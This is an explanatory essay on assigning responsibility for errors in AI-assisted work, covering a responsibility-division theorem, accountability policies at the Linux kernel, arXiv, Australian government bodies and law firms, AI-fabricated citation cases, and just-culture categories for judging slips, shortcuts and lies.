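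In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) argue mathematically that responsibility cannot always be fully assigned to individuals. They set four conditions for dividing it: only those who contributed to an outcome may bear responsibility for it, nobody's share may exceed what they could foresee, at least one share must be substantial, and the shares must add up to the whole. They prove that in their model no division can meet all four conditions once humans and AI agents influence each other in a loop and the agents are autonomous enough.

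The threshold is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of participants in the smallest such loop, so it is 0.5 for one person and one agent. An agent's autonomy here is the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and one for how independently it forms its beliefs. An agent that scores 0.8 and 0.7 has an autonomy of 0.56, which is above the 0.5 threshold. The consultancy's tool is far below it, because people had to approve everything the tool wrote before it reached the client.

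The proof requires the shares of responsibility to add up to the whole. Kiener would reject this, since he thinks several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm. The theorem also covers only individual responsibility, so it doesn't rule out collective responsibility for a group or firm. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves point to joint and several liability, under which a court can make each of several defendants liable for an entire harm.

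They also claim that no amount of extra oversight can solve the problem while the agents' autonomy stays the same. But a firm can usually reduce that autonomy, for example by requiring someone to read each report before it goes out. If it decides that this would cost too much, it has chosen to accept errors that no individual could catch, and the people who made that choice should answer for it.

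## Rules that assign responsibility before work is delivered

Policies in force in 2025 and 2026 at software projects, governments, law firms and a preprint server generally make people responsible for the work they submit, whatever tool produced it. Ensuring that they check the work is much harder. Two large American law firms had written rules requiring checks, but one still filed AI fabrications and the other soon faced new accusations.

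In Mintz's *Take a Human to Work Day*, the employment lawyer Corbin Carter advises employers to think about who validates AI output, who signs off on decisions it influences and how they document that oversight. Most of the rules below answer one of these questions.

### A named owner for each tool

Australia's federal government requires its agencies to name an owner for each use of AI that its policy covers. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, an agency must enter the owner's name and email address in a register, along with what the AI does and how risky it is. The owner must assess the AI's likely impact, monitor it and repeat the assessment when necessary. Agencies send the register to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months.

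This rule is particularly useful for AI agents, because an agent can keep running long after the person who set it up has changed jobs. The owner is also the obvious person to decide how much an agent may produce. But the owner of a tool isn't responsible for every document written with it. If the consultancy's head of research owned its AI tool, the analyst would still have to look up the forty references.

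Besides the paperwork, the main danger is that an owner may have no power. The standard recommends that an agency's most senior AI officials have "authority and influence", but its requirements for the owner of a single use are mostly about skills and knowledge. An owner who can see that a tool invents references but can't suspend it could easily become a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they couldn't prevent. Agencies may also split accountability between business and technology staff and let owners delegate their tasks. This can work well, but the register doesn't have to record who does what, so each owner may assume the other is monitoring the tool.

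### A signature that states what was checked

Each change to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, carries a "Signed-off-by" line with the name of a person who certifies that they have the right to contribute it. Under the kernel's policy *AI Coding Assistants*, AI agents must not add this line. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code and take "full responsibility for the contribution". The policy came out with version 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*.

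The certificate mainly covers licensing, so the signature doesn't show what the submitter tested. A longer version of the policy partly fixes this for bugs that people find with AI. The AI assistant must try to reproduce any non-trivial bug, then write a fix and test it. The report must list whatever the assistant couldn't build, test or reproduce, because the Linux kernel's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, "waste too much time" on unverified reports.

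An office could easily adopt a similar rule by asking staff to sign a specific statement of what they checked. If the analyst's draft had carried the note "I found 37 of the 40 articles and couldn't find the other three", the manager would have known what to do, but would have learned almost nothing from the word "reviewed". A specific statement is also easier to test, so people may think harder before they sign a false one. The rule fails when staff paste the same sentence into every draft, which can give them the false sense, described by Le and Kunz, that they have checked the work.

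The website arXiv, where researchers post papers before journal review, gives authors "full responsibility" for the content however they produced it, The Decoder reports. It tightened the penalty in 2026, and authors now face a one-year ban if a paper contains clear evidence that they didn't verify AI output, such as an invented reference or a leftover comment from the model. After the ban, their new papers must pass peer review before arXiv accepts them.

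Because the evidence is in the paper, arXiv doesn't need anyone to admit to using AI. But its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence". A citation to an article that doesn't exist can meet that standard, but crediting a real article with the wrong finding usually won't, because people also make that mistake without AI. AI tools with web search still make it fairly often. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) warned that arXiv might be unable to police the ban at scale, and some researchers feared that people would list co-authors without their consent.

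### Records of what the AI produced

The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* encourages contributors to state which tools they used, which parts of the work the tools affected and how they tested the result. If a few prompts produced most of the code, contributors should include them, but a summary is enough for a long session. Spelling corrections and other trivial uses are exempt. Contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject the submission without a detailed review.

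A good record can protect the worker as well as the employer. An analyst who saved the prompt, the output and each later version could show that the tool generated the false references, or that the manager had said to use the list unchanged. In Deloitte's case, comparing the source list before and after the AI tool completed the citations would probably show where the false ones came from.

Records take time to keep, and they do little good if nobody reads them until a client complains. They can also discourage people from relying on AI when it would help, as happened with Almog's freelancers. An employer could reduce this problem by reading the records only when investigating an error.

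A rule can also require records that a user can't obtain. The US General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, published a draft AI clause in March 2026 that placed responsibility for AI use "squarely" on its contractors, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026). In response to a later request for comments, CGP (2026), which represents contractors, objected that most of them use or integrate models run by other companies and can't compel those companies to disclose a model's intermediate steps. It argued that contractors "can only be responsible for matters within their control". The objection is fair when applied to the inner workings of another company's model, but it is a poor reason not to save and check prompts and outputs, which contractors do control.

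### Telling the client

When an Australian government agency asks consultants for quotes, new templates from the Department of Finance let it refuse or consent to the use of AI. If it consents, suppliers must state which systems they plan to use, how and to what extent. The contract then limits them to systems the agency has approved and requires them to check the output and keep detailed records.

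The government had already published model clauses on 17 March 2025 that covered consultants who use AI to prepare reports, according to AGS's *Legal update no. 327*. That was about three months after it hired Deloitte for the welfare review. Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*, note that the clauses weren't mandatory. The government also planned a clause making contractors fully responsible for their services "regardless of whether generative AI is used", as Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* reports. That clause would prevent a supplier from claiming that a client who agreed to the use of AI had also accepted the AI's errors.

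However, a client can't tell from a supplier's plan which passages will need checking. Deloitte's client had agreed to AI for analysing code, but the false references came from the citation work. The Australian Government Solicitor, which provides legal services to the government, has a more precise rule for its own lawyers. Under its policy (AGS, 2025), whoever asked for a document must know about any content developed with generative AI, and the responsible lawyer must take appropriate care before relying on that content. The Department of Finance is less strict with its own staff than with its suppliers. It tells staff that disclosure is "not always required".

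The law firm Lander & Rogers warns that the extra reporting and review involved in disclosure will take up agencies' and suppliers' resources and may make services more expensive. People who disclose AI use also tend to lose some trust, so a disclosure rule that applies to every supplier is fairer than one that puts honest suppliers at a disadvantage.

### Review by someone senior

Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading American law firm, let its lawyers use generative AI only after they had completed two training modules, which told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". According to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*, the training also warned lawyers that they would break the firm's policy if they didn't check AI output for themselves.

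On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell nevertheless filed an emergency motion containing AI fabrications in a bankruptcy case. Nine days later, partner Andrew Dietderich admitted this to the judge and took responsibility for missing the errors (Sullivan & Cromwell, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*, 2026). Another law firm in the case had spotted them. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype*, reports that a secondary review had also failed. The firm's policy made it easy to say that somebody had broken a rule, but neither the training nor the second review kept the errors out of court.

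Bloomberg Law's *Gordon Rees Admits AI Misuse in Hospital Bankruptcy, Repays Fees* (2025) reports that a lawyer at Gordon Rees, another large firm, lied to a court by denying that AI was used in filings with fabricated citations. The firm reimbursed more than $55,000 in legal fees and adopted a policy requiring a full check of the citations in every brief, according to Law360. A few months later, an opponent accused the firm of filing another brief with false citations. The partner involved had already been criticised over AI fabrications in a different case, according to Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026). Above the Law cautions that AI may not have produced the disputed citations. If they are false, though, the new policy failed whether or not AI produced them, because it required a check of every citation.

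Senior engineers could also spend much of the week reviewing code if they had to approve every AI-assisted change by a junior colleague, a rule that Amazon denies introducing. LLVM, a project that makes tools for building software, tries to leave this work to contributors. They are "fully accountable" for their work and must read everything an AI wrote before they ask anyone else to review it. If a contribution seems to break the policy, a maintainer can send a standard reply asking for further justification, and the project can eventually lock the discussion.

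The consultancy's manager could apply the same idea by returning a draft at the first false reference, without looking for others. The analyst would then have to check the whole list, so submitting the draft unchecked would no longer save time.

### Time for checking

LLVM's maintainers expect a contribution to be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. They recommend smaller or simpler contributions, which is a sensible way to limit the burden on reviewers but doesn't give an employee any time for checking.

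An employer could limit how much AI-written work it releases to what its staff have time to check. Suppose checking one summary against its 40 source articles takes four hours, and a team has 30 hours a week for this work. The team can then release seven summaries a week, however many its AI tool can write. If the manager wants ten, the firm has to find another 10 hours or agree with the client on a less thorough check.

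Budgeting hours for checks is the most expensive rule, because it uses up part of the time that the AI saved. A competitor that skips the checks can also charge less, unless the client asks every bidder how many hours it has allowed for them. And a budget can't ensure that anyone spends those hours checking. An analyst might book four hours to checking but work on another project, so the firm would still need a specific sign-off or a record of what the analyst opened.

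### Should managers treat AI agents like employees?

*Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends treating AI agents "less like new technology and more like employees". Each agent would have a defined role, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation. Employers would introduce agents gradually, and humans would stay responsible for oversight and risk. Fuller expects this to help leaders divide work between people and machines, and to make staff more willing to adopt agents that solve problems they already complain about.

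Wiles and colleagues warn against giving AI agents names and places on the organisation chart, because some managers in their experiment checked work less carefully when it came from an AI "employee". Krass adds that the employee label didn't increase adoption. The label could also hurt morale, and one manager told the researchers that putting AI on the chart was a way to make people feel easy to replace.

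Both sides want humans to remain responsible for what an agent does, though they disagree about calling it an "employee". Fuller's "explicit accountability" has to belong to a person, since nobody can discipline the agent. An employer could write down an agent's tasks, limits and review dates, as Fuller recommends, but call it a tool and put its owner's name on the organisation chart. Wiles and colleagues tested the label but not job descriptions or regular evaluation, so their results don't count against most of Fuller's advice.

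### Which rules have evidence behind them

The policies are based mostly on judgement. The people who wrote them give reasons but no counts of errors from before and after the policies took effect. Experiments help somewhat, although most measured something other than errors in finished work.

| Rule or practice | What supports or tests it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calling an AI agent an employee | Randomised experiment with managers | Weaker checking in one subgroup, no clear effect overall |
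| Disclosing AI use | Randomised experiments | Less trust in the person; no test of whether readers then find more errors |
| Letting an evaluator see how often people rely on AI | Randomised experiment with paid freelancers | Less reliance on the AI and lower accuracy |
| Making people justify their checks | Experiments with imaginary jobs | People who felt more accountable reported less complacency |
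| Allowing more time | One of the same experiments, indirectly | Low accountability went with complacency mainly when work was both complex and urgent |
| Naming an owner | The policymakers' judgement | No measured effect on errors |
| Senior review | Judgement, and cases in which it failed | The cases can't show how many errors it catches |

A large firm could run its own test of a rule by introducing it in randomly chosen teams first, then comparing how many planted errors teams miss with and without it.

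### Fair blame for three versions of the same error

These rules make it clearer who had which duty, but not how severely to treat someone who failed in it. Aviation and medicine use an approach called just culture, or fair blame, which bases the response on how people behaved rather than on how much harm followed. This avoids punishing every mistake, which would lead an airline's pilots to hide them, and excusing everything, which would let dangerous conduct continue.

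David Marx, an engineer who worked in aviation before turning to healthcare, popularised a version with three categories. A slip is an unintended act, such as misreading a label, and the employer should support the person and try to make the slip less likely. A risky shortcut is a choice whose danger the person doesn't see or wrongly thinks is justified, often because everyone around them does the same. The employer should coach the person and remove whatever makes the shortcut attractive. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustifiable risk, and it deserves a sanction.

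The psychologist James Reason suggested asking whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing one person is unlikely to prevent a repeat. Aviation rewards people for reporting their own mistakes. Under a system that NASA has run since 1976, American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a licence suspension. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

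Just culture doesn't require anyone to work out why a language model invented a particular title. Killoran and Park point out that aviation investigators can rarely trace a failure completely, yet they can still hold people responsible for their decisions. The harder problem in an office is who decides which category applies. Airlines have outside investigators, but the partner who judges an analyst may have approved the analyst's deadline. Someone from outside the project should make that decision, and should ask whether they would decide the same way if no client had complained.

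Suppose the analyst looks up all forty references and removes two invented ones, but misses a third because its title closely resembles that of a real article by the same researcher. The analyst shouldn't receive a warning for this slip, even though a false reference reached the client. The firm could make the check more reliable by requiring a working link to each article.

Suppose the manager asks for the finished summary within an hour, and the analyst sends the list unchecked. If most of the team would have done the same, a warning would punish the analyst for the manager's schedule. The manager took a risky shortcut by setting a deadline that left no time to check, and the decision was reckless if they knew that the tool invented references and that nobody would look them up. The analyst could still have taken a few seconds to write "references not checked" at the top. The analyst should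 get coaching for leaving that out, unless previous analysts got into trouble for being honest.

In the last version, the manager asks whether the analyst looked up the titles, and the analyst falsely says yes. The deadline may explain why the analyst skipped the check, but it doesn't excuse the lie, which also removes the manager's best reason to do the check. Lying about the check is worse than skipping it and deserves a sanction even if all forty references turn out to be real.
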